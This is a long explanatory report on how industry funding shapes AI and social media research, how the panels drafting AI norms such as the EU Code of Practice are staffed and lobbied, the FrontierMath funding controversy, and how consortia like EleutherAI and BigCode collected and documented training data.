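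Industrial selection occurs when a company funds researchers whose views or methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. Drug companies did this with medicines for irregular heartbeats, funding scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. The funding helped many of those scientists become prominent.

Suppose, for example, that 100 researchers each publish one study on whether a product causes harm. Half run short experiments, which find harm 20% of the time. The other half follow users for years and find harm 60% of the time. The company then gives grants to 20 of the researchers who run short experiments. Each of them can now publish five studies instead of one, and no researcher changes their methods or results.

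| Kind of study | Without the grants | With the grants |
|---|---|---|
| Short experiments | 50 studies, 10 find harm | 130 studies, 26 find harm |
| Long-term studies | 50 studies, 30 find harm | 50 studies, 30 find harm |
| All studies | 100 studies, 40 find harm (40%) | 180 studies, 56 find harm (31%) |

The literature now leans toward finding the product safe, even though the researchers were honest, so a reader who counts studies will think it safer than before. A critic who compares studies by funding will see that 20% of the funded ones found harm, compared with 45% of the others, and may accuse the funded researchers of bias. But among short experiments alone, funded and unfunded studies found harm equally often.

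The effect can outlast the grants. If universities hire researchers in proportion to what each group has published, about 72 of the next 100 will run short experiments. Even if all 100 run one study each without company money, only 31% of those studies will find harm.

This doesn't show which method is better. The company has misled readers if short experiments miss slow harms, but its money has moved the literature closer to the truth if the long-term studies mistake the effects of other causes for harm. Readers can partly guard against being misled by comparing studies that use the same method instead of counting them all together.

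### Undisclosed ties in social media research

A more detailed count of industry ties covers research on social media rather than AI models. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had been funded or employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had collaborated with those companies' staff. They counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which was three to five years.

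In 49% of the articles, at least one author had a tie to industry. Readers could have discovered a tie from only 20% of the articles, and 13% explicitly declared competing interests. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the team thought they should have disclosed. Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit all their published social media research and correct the record where authors broke the rules, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026).

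The definition of a tie was broad. The most common kind was past collaboration, so a professor who had once written a paper with someone at Microsoft could count even if no money changed hands. Only 21% of individual authors had any tie, but one such author was enough for the whole article to count. The method could also miss ties. When the researchers checked the CVs of academics who had edited these articles, they found that public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics.

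The support went to a fairly small group. The team added up the years in which each author had received funding from a company or collaborated with it, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie to a company. Companies may have made these authors prominent, or may have sought them out because they were already prominent.

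Of the articles with an academic editor, 35% also had an editor with a recent industry tie. The team estimated that about 80% of the articles had a tie somewhere among the authors, editors and reviewers. This figure is much less reliable because it treats 82 reviewers who had agreed to publish their names as representative of all the anonymous ones.

The ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. In the other three areas (mental health, social networks and political behaviour), they were about as common as in the whole sample. This pattern fits the worry that companies prefer research that puts responsibility on users. The team does not claim to have shown that funding caused it, since companies may have supported people who were already interested in misinformation.

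The researchers disclosed some industry ties of their own. Google and Meta had paid for conference accommodation for two of them, and those two belong to a centre that has taken funding and computing credits from Microsoft. The researchers did not release their data because it would identify individuals, so other people can't easily check their classifications.

These percentages can't be applied to AI research, which has different journals, companies and disclosure habits. But an AI researcher may need a company's model just as a social media researcher needs a platform's data, and in both cases the company can choose whom to help. If the pattern of topics also carried over, companies would back plenty of research on how to filter training data and little on whether developers should have asked permission to use it. None of these teams tested whether it does.

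### The comparison with tobacco

In 1954, American tobacco companies bought a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a research committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent over $130 million on independent research that had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of this money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually decided what to fund. They rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous, but supported research into other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping birds as pets. Litigation revealed the companies' motives in 1998.

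Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding of academics can serve the same purposes, such as improving a company's image and finding sympathetic experts. They checked the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among those whose funding sources they could establish, 52% had received money directly from a large technology company. The figure was 58% for professors who had published on the ethics of AI, and 97% when past jobs and support during graduate study were also counted.

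These percentages rest on small numbers. The 58% is 19 of the 33 ethics faculty whose funding was known, and the team couldn't establish the funding of another 16. Including those 16 in the total lowers the share with known company funding to 39%. Readers could easily miss this because the New Statesman (2021) reported the 58% as a share of the "surveyed" ethics faculty. Among professors who worked on any kind of AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had taken company money, which is also 58%. That counts against the idea that companies single out ethicists.

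The analogy has other weaknesses, which Abdalla and Abdalla largely concede. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much easier to show that cigarettes caused a death than that an algorithm damaged democracy. The two researchers also had no internal documents like those from the tobacco trials, so they do not claim that the companies set out to manipulate academics. They chose the comparison partly for the disgust it provokes, because early readers had insisted that peer review was enough protection. They replied that medical researchers also had peer review and did not consider it a solution.

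According to a 2025 article by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, four Meta employees have since given the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company suppressed research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions were meant to protect children's privacy. The allegations resemble the tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew, but they concern Meta's internal research, not its grants to universities.

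Some academics think the remedy is to refuse the money. More than 800 signed a letter asking universities to ban fossil fuel funding for climate research, according to *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)*. For AI, Abdalla and Abdalla suggest the milder step of separating ethics research from computer science departments, which could keep taking company money for technical problems (The Register, 2021).

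### The case for working with companies

Companies have expertise and equipment that academics need. Google researchers produced BERT, a language model that much later research built on, and collaborations between companies and universities have led to other important advances. Academics who work with a company can also learn which problems matter in practice. For example, a method of filtering training data might work well on a university's small model but fail on a large one, and the company is better able to test this.

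Even critics such as Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an absolute barrier between companies and universities, because collaboration gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get and helps them turn findings into products and policies. But the benefits may have a limit. In an Italian study that Bosten and Kleinberg cite, academics with more industry funding produced more research, but only up to a certain level of funding.

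Defenders can also point out that a correlation between funding and findings doesn't prove bias. Companies may choose good researchers, or researchers who already agree with them. In either case, the money hasn't changed anyone's mind. This is a good defence of the individual researchers but a weaker one of the literature, because a company that funds only people who agree with it can still change what most studies find.

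Working for a company doesn't always silence people either. Timnit Gebru was working at Google when she helped write a well-known critique of large language models. But Google fired her after she refused to retract it, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues.

Industry ties seem least worrying when others can repeat the work, as they can when researchers release a data filter. The ties matter more when the question is whether a company should have collected the data at all, or when only the company's chosen partners can see the evidence.

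### Foundations and governments

Gebru said in 2020 that AI researchers needed alternatives to corporate and military funding, according to VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*. Foundations and civilian agencies are the obvious candidates, but they also choose whom to support. A foundation that funds only people who share its fears about AI could skew the literature just as the company in the worked example did. Critics of industry funding are open to the same objection. A Templeton charity and the Knight Foundation supported the 2025 article by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, and someone who disagrees with it could say that these funders picked researchers who were already worried about technology companies.

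Government money can come with political pressure. Tobacco companies worked with American politicians to block federal health funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them. More recently, the US government has cut or ended funding for some research on social media, especially on misinformation. A researcher in that field who turns down company money on principle may now find little public money to replace it.

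Unlike companies, public and philanthropic funders usually have no product whose sales depend on the findings. But the distinction can be blurry. Gnewuch and Ruas counted a funder as industry only if it was neither public nor non-profit, so a technology billionaire's foundation would count as non-industry. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, has such a foundation, and Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report that he took advice on which AI ethicists it should fund.

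## Who pays for and sits on the bodies that write the norms?

A company can affect what readers believe by paying for a single study, but by influencing a panel that writes guidance, it can affect every developer that follows that guidance. To judge how independent such a panel is, readers need to know who pays for it, who drafts and reviews its guidance, and what interests the drafters must declare.

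### Three international texts

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. Its second edition appeared in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The latest edition of the Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) appeared in July 2026, following a conference organised by Singapore. The first edition came out of a similar conference in April 2025. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can comply with parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

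| | Safety report (2026) | Singapore Consensus (2026) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supports it | The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, supply the secretariat | A Singapore government agency and two non-governmental groups, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, supply the secretariat | The European Commission pays contractors to help; the drafters are unpaid |
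| Who drafts | Over 30 writers, mostly from universities and research institutes | Writers from universities, non-governmental groups and the Singapore agency, with a 14-member steering committee | 13 academics and other independent experts |
| Who comments | Nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies, senior researchers, civil society groups and 18 industry reviewers | Over 100 contributors, including company staff | About 1,000 participants, with extra workshops for companies that make models |
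| Information on interests | Writers' institutions, but only the names of informal reviewers | Contributors' institutions | Drafters must declare their interests to the EU's AI Office, which may publish them |

None of the safety report's writers lists a frontier developer as an employer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers, but the writers state that they had full discretion over the content and used feedback where they thought it appropriate, so a company could object to a passage but not block it. The list of reviewers doesn't show which passages changed after an objection. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, is listed under civil society.

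Contributor lists give an incomplete picture of people's interests. The Singapore Consensus lists Jaan Tallinn under the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but he also led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. The safety report names James Manyika, a senior Google executive, among its informal reviewers without giving anyone's employer. Both ties are public knowledge, so neither man was hiding anything, but readers who don't already know about them won't learn of them from the lists.

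Companies have a larger role in Singapore. The steering committee includes Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Staff from those four companies contributed, as did staff from Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Their involvement seems fairly harmless in a list of research topics, since developers have nothing to comply with. But the 2026 edition also has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which act on other computer systems with some autonomy. It sets out ten principles, such as human oversight, and draws on developers' accounts of their own practices. Companies could therefore meet some of the principles without changing those practices.

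Several people also serve on more than one of these panels. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the safety report, sat on the steering committee in Singapore and chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU Code. Five of the Code's 13 drafters were also writers, advisers or reviewers of the safety report. Rules about company money do not address this overlap. Reappointing experienced people saves time, and few researchers know the subject well enough to serve. But when the three texts agree, a legislator should not treat them as three independent opinions.

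### Bodies that companies join

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium admitted companies and universities on similar terms. Amazon and Apple joined alongside Cornell, Princeton and the Free Software Foundation, according to Inside INdiana Business. Public funding kept the consortium from depending on companies, but a federal agency ran it, so the government controlled its agenda. That agenda changed after the 2024 election. The Department of Commerce had formed the consortium after an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That March, Wired reported that the agency had sent members a revised agreement, which dropped AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

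Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and supplied its early funding. They gave non-profits seats on the board and invited civil society groups to join. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020. It complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, but the Partnership did not support a ban.

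A body that needs its corporate members to stay will find it hard to call for a ban on something they sell. It can still be useful, because those members may accept milder guidance from a body they belong to. But a civil society group that joins lends its reputation to the body whether or not anyone takes the group's advice, and leaving may be the only way to stop doing so.

### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

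The AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess serious risks and protect the models against cyberattack. The Code turns these duties into more detailed commitments. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law, while those that don't must show this another way.

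In its *Call for expression of interest to participate in the drawing-up* (2024), the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, said it would choose academics or other independent experts to chair four working groups. The chairs could have no financial or other interest that might affect their independence, and they had to declare any direct or indirect interests related to the drafting. The office said it might publish the declarations.

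The chairs were unpaid, although the office expected them to work every week from September 2024 to April 2025. This kept them from depending on a fee, but it favoured people whose employers would let them spend months on the project. It also made those employers' funding relevant.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 30 September 2024. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2025) reports 427 submissions to the initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The 13 chairs and vice-chairs had to turn these submissions into a single text.

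Model makers also had their own workshops with the chairs, because the Code was for them. The discussions followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), officials promised to send high-level minutes to all participants. Sources told the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the minutes never arrived.

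Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which the two groups published in April 2025, describes how differently the other participants were treated. They had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and officials normally took the ten most popular. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or use a chat function. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen to look for allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process.

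Companies also complained. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true by headcount. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, objected to overly prescriptive rules and to working groups led by "members of civil society", though the leaders were mostly academic experts.

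The third draft then moved closer to the companies' position on at least two subjects. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for developers to have the option of whether to consider the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the drafters moved it to the list of optional risks. On training data, earlier drafts required "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. The third draft replaced this with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", which a company could make without learning much about the datasets.

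The timing doesn't prove that lobbying caused these changes, and Corporate Europe Observatory exists to oppose corporate influence. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the drafters' own argument about discrimination was that the makers of a general-purpose model can't know all its uses, so companies that build products with it should be responsible for human rights violations. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) answered that the AI Act makes model developers assess all systemic risks regardless of anyone else's duties. The final text is a compromise. Fundamental rights are still missing from the list of risks that every developer of an advanced model must assess, but each developer must also list other risks that its own model could pose.

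The three contractors that the Commission had hired to help run the process also had ties to companies. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, and the Centre for European Policy Studies counted Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not necessarily a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Insiders said that the contractors summarised participants' comments for the drafters. If so, the people who summarised the comments apparently faced looser rules on conflicts of interest than the 13 people who wrote the text.

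Access became even more unequal in the last weeks before publication. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a non-profit, claimed that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They blame the importance some officials placed on getting signatures. A company that might refuse to sign could ask for concessions, but a writers' group had no such leverage. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government added pressure with a letter against the Code. Conflict-of-interest rules for the drafters could not have prevented any of this, because it depended on what the Commission wanted rather than on the drafters' financial interests.

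The Code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen recommended it to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a total of 24, and the Commission updates its list as it confirms signatures. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it avoided the commitments on copyright and on documenting models.

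Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the Code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). Apple and Hugging Face are not on the Commission's list of signatories either, although all three were reportedly invited to the companies' workshops. A company could therefore help shape the text without being bound by it. Signatories have kept a role through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to ensure companies apply the Code consistently.

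### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

Unlike the EU drafters, many contributors to FrontierMath did not know who was involved in the process. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing AI models, released in November 2024 by the research institute Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its several hundred difficult problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

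In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch wrote on LessWrong, an online forum, that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, and it had not named OpenAI. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors hadn't known that OpenAI would have exclusive access to the problems, and that most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

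OpenAI's access to the problems mattered more than its money, because it had most of the problems and their solutions and could in principle have trained a model on them. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do so. Epoch was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep to itself, which is better protection than a promise. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. The difference from OpenAI's December result is not evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 on a different set of problems and may have let it use more computing power.

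Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors from the start, and Epoch promised to be more open with them in future. It published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see, and it now discloses the arrangement alongside the benchmark. These changes came after the mathematicians had done the work. OpenAI funded a useful test that might not otherwise have existed, but the secrecy prevented contributors from deciding whether to work on those terms and left readers unable to judge OpenAI's result properly when the company announced it.

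### The philosophers' letter

Philosophers who write about AI ethics also help shape norms, and many of their journals have weak rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, or none. In a July 2026 open letter, the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender asked all philosophy journals to require authors to declare relevant conflicts. O'Connor had also worked with Bak-Coleman on the 2025 article about industry influence. According to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), she told *Science* that philosophy and industry had become much more closely connected over the previous five years.

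The extract in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* proposes a rule that covers jobs, consulting, grants and investments. The rule also covers ties that involve no payment, such as access to a company's data or models and close personal relationships with its employees. Disclosing access would reveal a kind of dependence that a declaration of funding leaves out.

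O'Connor and Callender point out in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* that medical journals and universities tightened their conflict-of-interest rules after the tobacco industry's conduct became public. About 170 people had signed the letter when they wrote. Someone from *The Journal of Philosophy* commented that its editors would consider the proposal before they reopened submissions.

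Several critics accepted the basic idea of disclosure. Patrick Lin, who signed, worried about the burden of reporting every trip a conference sponsor had paid for, and about where disclosure would end. He noted that *Science* also asks about personal beliefs that might interfere with an unbiased publication process. Callender answered that paid travel had been one of the drug industry's best-known gifts to doctors, but conceded that deciding what to disclose is tricky. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to disclosure but asked whether journals would later refuse to review work with industry ties. Callender said he and O'Connor were asking only for transparency, though he personally thought cutting ties was justified in special cases such as tobacco and public health.

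Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, agrees that readers should know who funded an argument. He writes that a philosopher can mislead without making a false step, by giving weak objections plenty of space and strong ones a few sentences. But he thinks the letter addresses the smaller problem. He says that most work in AI ethics is critical of AI, and that philosophers find it easier to publish criticism and win grants for it. He also argues that the Mellon Foundation, a major funder of the humanities, steers researchers towards social justice. In his view, a few industry-funded enthusiasts make the literature less one-sided, and he fears that disclosure will help hostile colleagues identify and shun them.

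Callender replied that biased work can do harm even in small amounts. Public and non-profit bodies funded most of the research linking tobacco to cancer, and a handful of scientists still had a large effect on climate change denial, because industry-funded work reached legislators and the media. This is a good answer to the claim that a few enthusiasts don't matter, but it doesn't address Kumar's point about other funders. The letter can accommodate that point, since by Kumar's own account it calls for disclosure of all external funding. Kumar disclosed his own funding, from the PPE Research Consortium and the John Templeton Foundation, and said he had taken none from AI companies.

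### Which safeguards work?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but it can fail even when everyone discloses honestly. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they didn't. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated more because they expected their advice to be discounted. Valuing coins is very different from writing a technical standard, but officials reading guidance on AI face a similar problem, because they may learn that a drafter has a tie to a company without knowing how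 much to adjust for it.

The evidence is more direct in medicine, where panels of doctors write treatment guidelines and many of those doctors take money from drug companies. In 2011 Jennifer Neuman and colleagues examined 14 North American panels on diabetes and high cholesterol. Of the 288 members, 52% had a financial conflict of interest, including 8 of the 73 who had formally declared that they had none.

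In 2020, Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether such ties affect recommendations. Guidelines whose authors had conflicts of interest were 26% more likely to favour the drug or device in question. But the estimate came from only 86 guidelines, and its margin of error ran from 7% less likely to 69% more likely. It is reasonable to suspect an effect, but medical research has not settled its size.

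Panels can instead limit how many people with conflicts of interest they admit. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that such people be a minority on any guideline panel, that chairs have no conflicts, and that funders take no part in writing the guidelines. Neuman's figures suggest that the common objection that all the real experts have ties is often exaggerated. On government-sponsored panels, 16% of members had conflicts, compared with 69% on the others. But the study didn't test whether panels with fewer conflicts gave better advice. AI panels may find the limit harder to meet on model security, where many of the experts work for the companies.

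Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, lets a panel keep a conflicted expert's knowledge. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of committees that advised the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs between 2001 and 2004. At least one member disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members were recused. When the researchers removed the conflicted members' votes, the margins usually became less favourable to the drug, but no majority changed sides, so recusal might rarely have changed an outcome. However, conflicted members may have persuaded others during the discussion, which the calculation leaves out. A stricter rule would let such experts answer questions and then leave the room. The EU attempted something similar by separating companies from drafters.

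When several funders pool their money and someone else decides how to spend it, no single company can punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing a grant. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked this way since 1980, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two major studies linking air pollution to earlier deaths. The reanalysis largely confirmed the studies' results, which industry critics had attacked. One success doesn't show that the model always works. AI companies compete with one another but may all dislike the same rule, and a fund supported only by them would lack the government money that helps to offset such shared interests.

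Publishing comments on a draft lets outsiders compare what companies asked for with what they got. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received over 60 submissions on a draft released in March 2025. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The report's working group summarised the comments and explained how it had responded, but it did not say who had made them, because its feedback form had promised privacy. Anonymity may encourage a company's employee to be frank, but it also hides the company's lobbying. A panel could keep individuals' names private and still publish what organisations send. With the EU Code, outsiders learned that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording on discrimination only because campaigners obtained the companies' confidential papers.

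## How have research consortia changed the way training data is collected and documented?

Since 2020, research groups have released some of the largest public datasets for training AI. Anyone can download these datasets and see what they contain, so they are easier to check than consensus statements. At first the groups mostly considered whether text was available, but they have increasingly considered who made it, what terms apply to it, and whether its creator objects to its use. Companies have used the data more readily than they have adopted the groups' rules for collecting it.

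### The Pile and its pirated books

At the end of 2020, EleutherAI released the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions and web pages. OpenAI had not released the text it used to train GPT-3, so the Pile gave researchers outside the big companies something comparable to train on. The paper describing the dataset, *The Pile* (2021) by Leo Gao, Stella Biderman and colleagues, names every source and records whether the material was public, whether collecting it complied with the website's terms, and whether its authors had agreed. EleutherAI later added a standard form of documentation, *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022). The group required disclosure of what was in the data but did not require permission to include it.

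One of the sources, Books3, contained the text of nearly 200,000 books. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, had compiled it from Bibliotik, a site whose members shared pirated copies, and the paper disclosed this origin. The datasheet's reference for Books3 is one of Presser's tweets.

Meta disclosed in February 2023 that it had trained its first LLaMA model partly on Books3. That August, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic identified more than 170,000 of the books, including novels by Stephen King and Zadie Smith. The Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the site that hosted Books3 to take it down. Authors sued several companies. Meta won one of these cases in June 2025, although the judge suggested that authors with better evidence of lost sales might succeed. Anthropic had also downloaded Books3, but the $1.5 billion settlement it agreed to in September 2025 covered books from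 two other pirate libraries.

EleutherAI's disclosure reached the third grade of evidence, a rule carried out where others can check it, and Reisner did check it. Companies then abandoned the practice. In July 2023, Meta described Llama 2's training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason for disclosing less. Competition probably mattered as well. Disclosure did not reach the fourth grade, which requires developers to keep to a norm even when it is against their interests. The norm also gave companies a reason to break it, since a company that listed its sources honestly was easier to sue than one that did not disclose them.

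### How the Common Pile checked licences

EleutherAI and its partners responded by looking for text that nobody could object to on copyright grounds. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor they released in June 2025, which has 30 sources and is nearly ten times the size of the Pile. The team accepted only works that were in the public domain or under an open licence, meaning one that lets anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. That ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

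Applying this rule took a lot of manual work, because licence labels on the internet are often wrong. Someone who doesn't own a work can repost it with a licence that the owner never gave, which the team calls licence laundering. For example, a stranger could upload a copyrighted lecture to YouTube and mark it as free to reuse. The team therefore hand-picked over 2,000 YouTube channels that published their own material, then transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. It left out some popular sources, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, because it didn't trust their licence information.

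The team searched 52 snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, for pages with a Creative Commons licence. The licence might cover only part of a page, such as a photograph on a news site, so the team inspected the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most text and kept only those whose entire content was openly licensed.

A licence on a collection can also mislead people about the rights to its contents. Dolma and FineWeb, two large sets of web text, have an open licence that covers only the collection. The web pages in them still belong to whoever wrote them.

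Several other groups have built datasets on similar principles. Kandpal and colleagues compare them as follows:

| Dataset | Size in terabytes | How its rule or contents differ |
|---|---|---|
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 | Includes conversations from the site Hacker News, which have no open licence |
| KL3M | 3 | Rejects the licence that Wikipedia uses, so it consists almost entirely of government documents |
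| Common Corpus | 7.4 | Covers more languages and less English, and does not keep a licence record for every document |
| Common Pile | 7.6 | Mainly English, with sources chosen for reliable licence information |

The comparison comes from a competitor, but readers can check it because all these datasets are public. The team admits that its dataset probably contains some unlicensed text. For instance, a government report in the public domain may quote a copyrighted book, and owners may have changed their licences since the team collected the data in late 2024.

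The Common Pile provides the third grade of evidence about its own builders, who released the data and the code, but much weaker evidence about anyone else. The Mozilla Foundation and Sutter Hill Ventures, a venture capital firm, helped pay for the work, and the contributors included staff of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. None of these organizations was competing to release the most capable model.

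### Does careful curation cost too much?

Kandpal and colleagues trained small models in the same way on different datasets to test a possible objection from developers, that strict rules leave them with too little text or with text too dull to teach a model much. Each model had 1.7 billion weights and learned from 28 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on the three other openly licensed datasets on every test. It also beat a model trained on the original Pile on all but two tests.

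FineWeb, whose builders did not select pages by licence, still produced the best model on most tests. The Common Pile did better on scientific and scholarly knowledge and clearly worse on everyday common sense. This is plausible because scientists and governments often publish under open licences, while hobby bloggers rarely think to add one.

The team then trained larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights. The version trained on a trillion tokens beat models trained with similar amounts of computing on more than half of the tests and was especially good at code. A second version, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Meta's Llama 2. These comparison models dated from 2023 and 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is similar in size, did better on most tests but was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

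The objection about quality therefore looks fairly weak. The objection about quantity is stronger, because the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train Comma on two trillion tokens, and repetition brings diminishing returns. A company that wanted 36 trillion tokens of openly licensed text would first have to find much more of it.

How much performance a model loses also depends on which rule its developer follows. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025), from two Swiss universities, tested a milder rule that leaves out websites that opt out of AI data collection. They found almost no loss of general knowledge, but their models got worse at specialised subjects such as biomedicine when the training data excluded the major publishers. The models had about 1.5 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

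The same universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, went on to build Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and released it in September 2025 in two versions, the larger with 70 billion weights. Honouring websites' refusals removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of their text in other languages. Their experience suggests that a developer can respect refusals and still train on a very large dataset, while one that accepts only openly licensed text has to give up most of the web.

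### Asking permission, and letting people refuse

BigScience, a year-long project that Hugging Face coordinated from 2021, tried to build consent into how it handled data. More than 1,000 researchers took part, using a French public supercomputer. They assembled ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte dataset in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and trained the BLOOM model on it.

Jernite and colleagues (2022) wrote the project's data governance plan, under which organisations that already held text would keep control of it. An archive or newspaper, for example, would act as custodian of its material. Developers would apply to use the material for a stated purpose, and a separate stewardship body would help negotiate terms and handle complaints from people who appear in the data.

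BigScience carried out part of this plan. It asked permission from providers it could identify, such as the French newspaper *Le Monde*. It kept each source separate until late in the process, so the team could still trace or remove it, and released different parts on different terms. But about 38% of ROOTS came from a general collection of web pages, and nobody had asked the pages' authors for permission. BigScience's practice reached the third grade where it obtained permission, but not for the web pages.

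Hugging Face then started BigCode with ServiceNow, a software company. The group compiled The Stack, a collection of code from GitHub, where programmers share their work. The first version held about three terabytes of code in 30 programming languages. BigCode included only code under licences that placed few restrictions on reuse, and it let programmers ask for their code to be removed.

Programmers could check whether the dataset included their work by entering their GitHub username in a search tool called Am I in The Stack. If it did, they could ask for its removal through their GitHub account, which confirmed that they owned it. BigCode then left the code out of the next version of the dataset, and trained its StarCoder models after making the removals. This is third-grade evidence, because programmers could search the new version to see whether BigCode had removed their code. Kandpal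 and colleagues later relied on BigCode's licence checks when they chose code for the Common Pile, so some of BigCode's work has spread through reuse.
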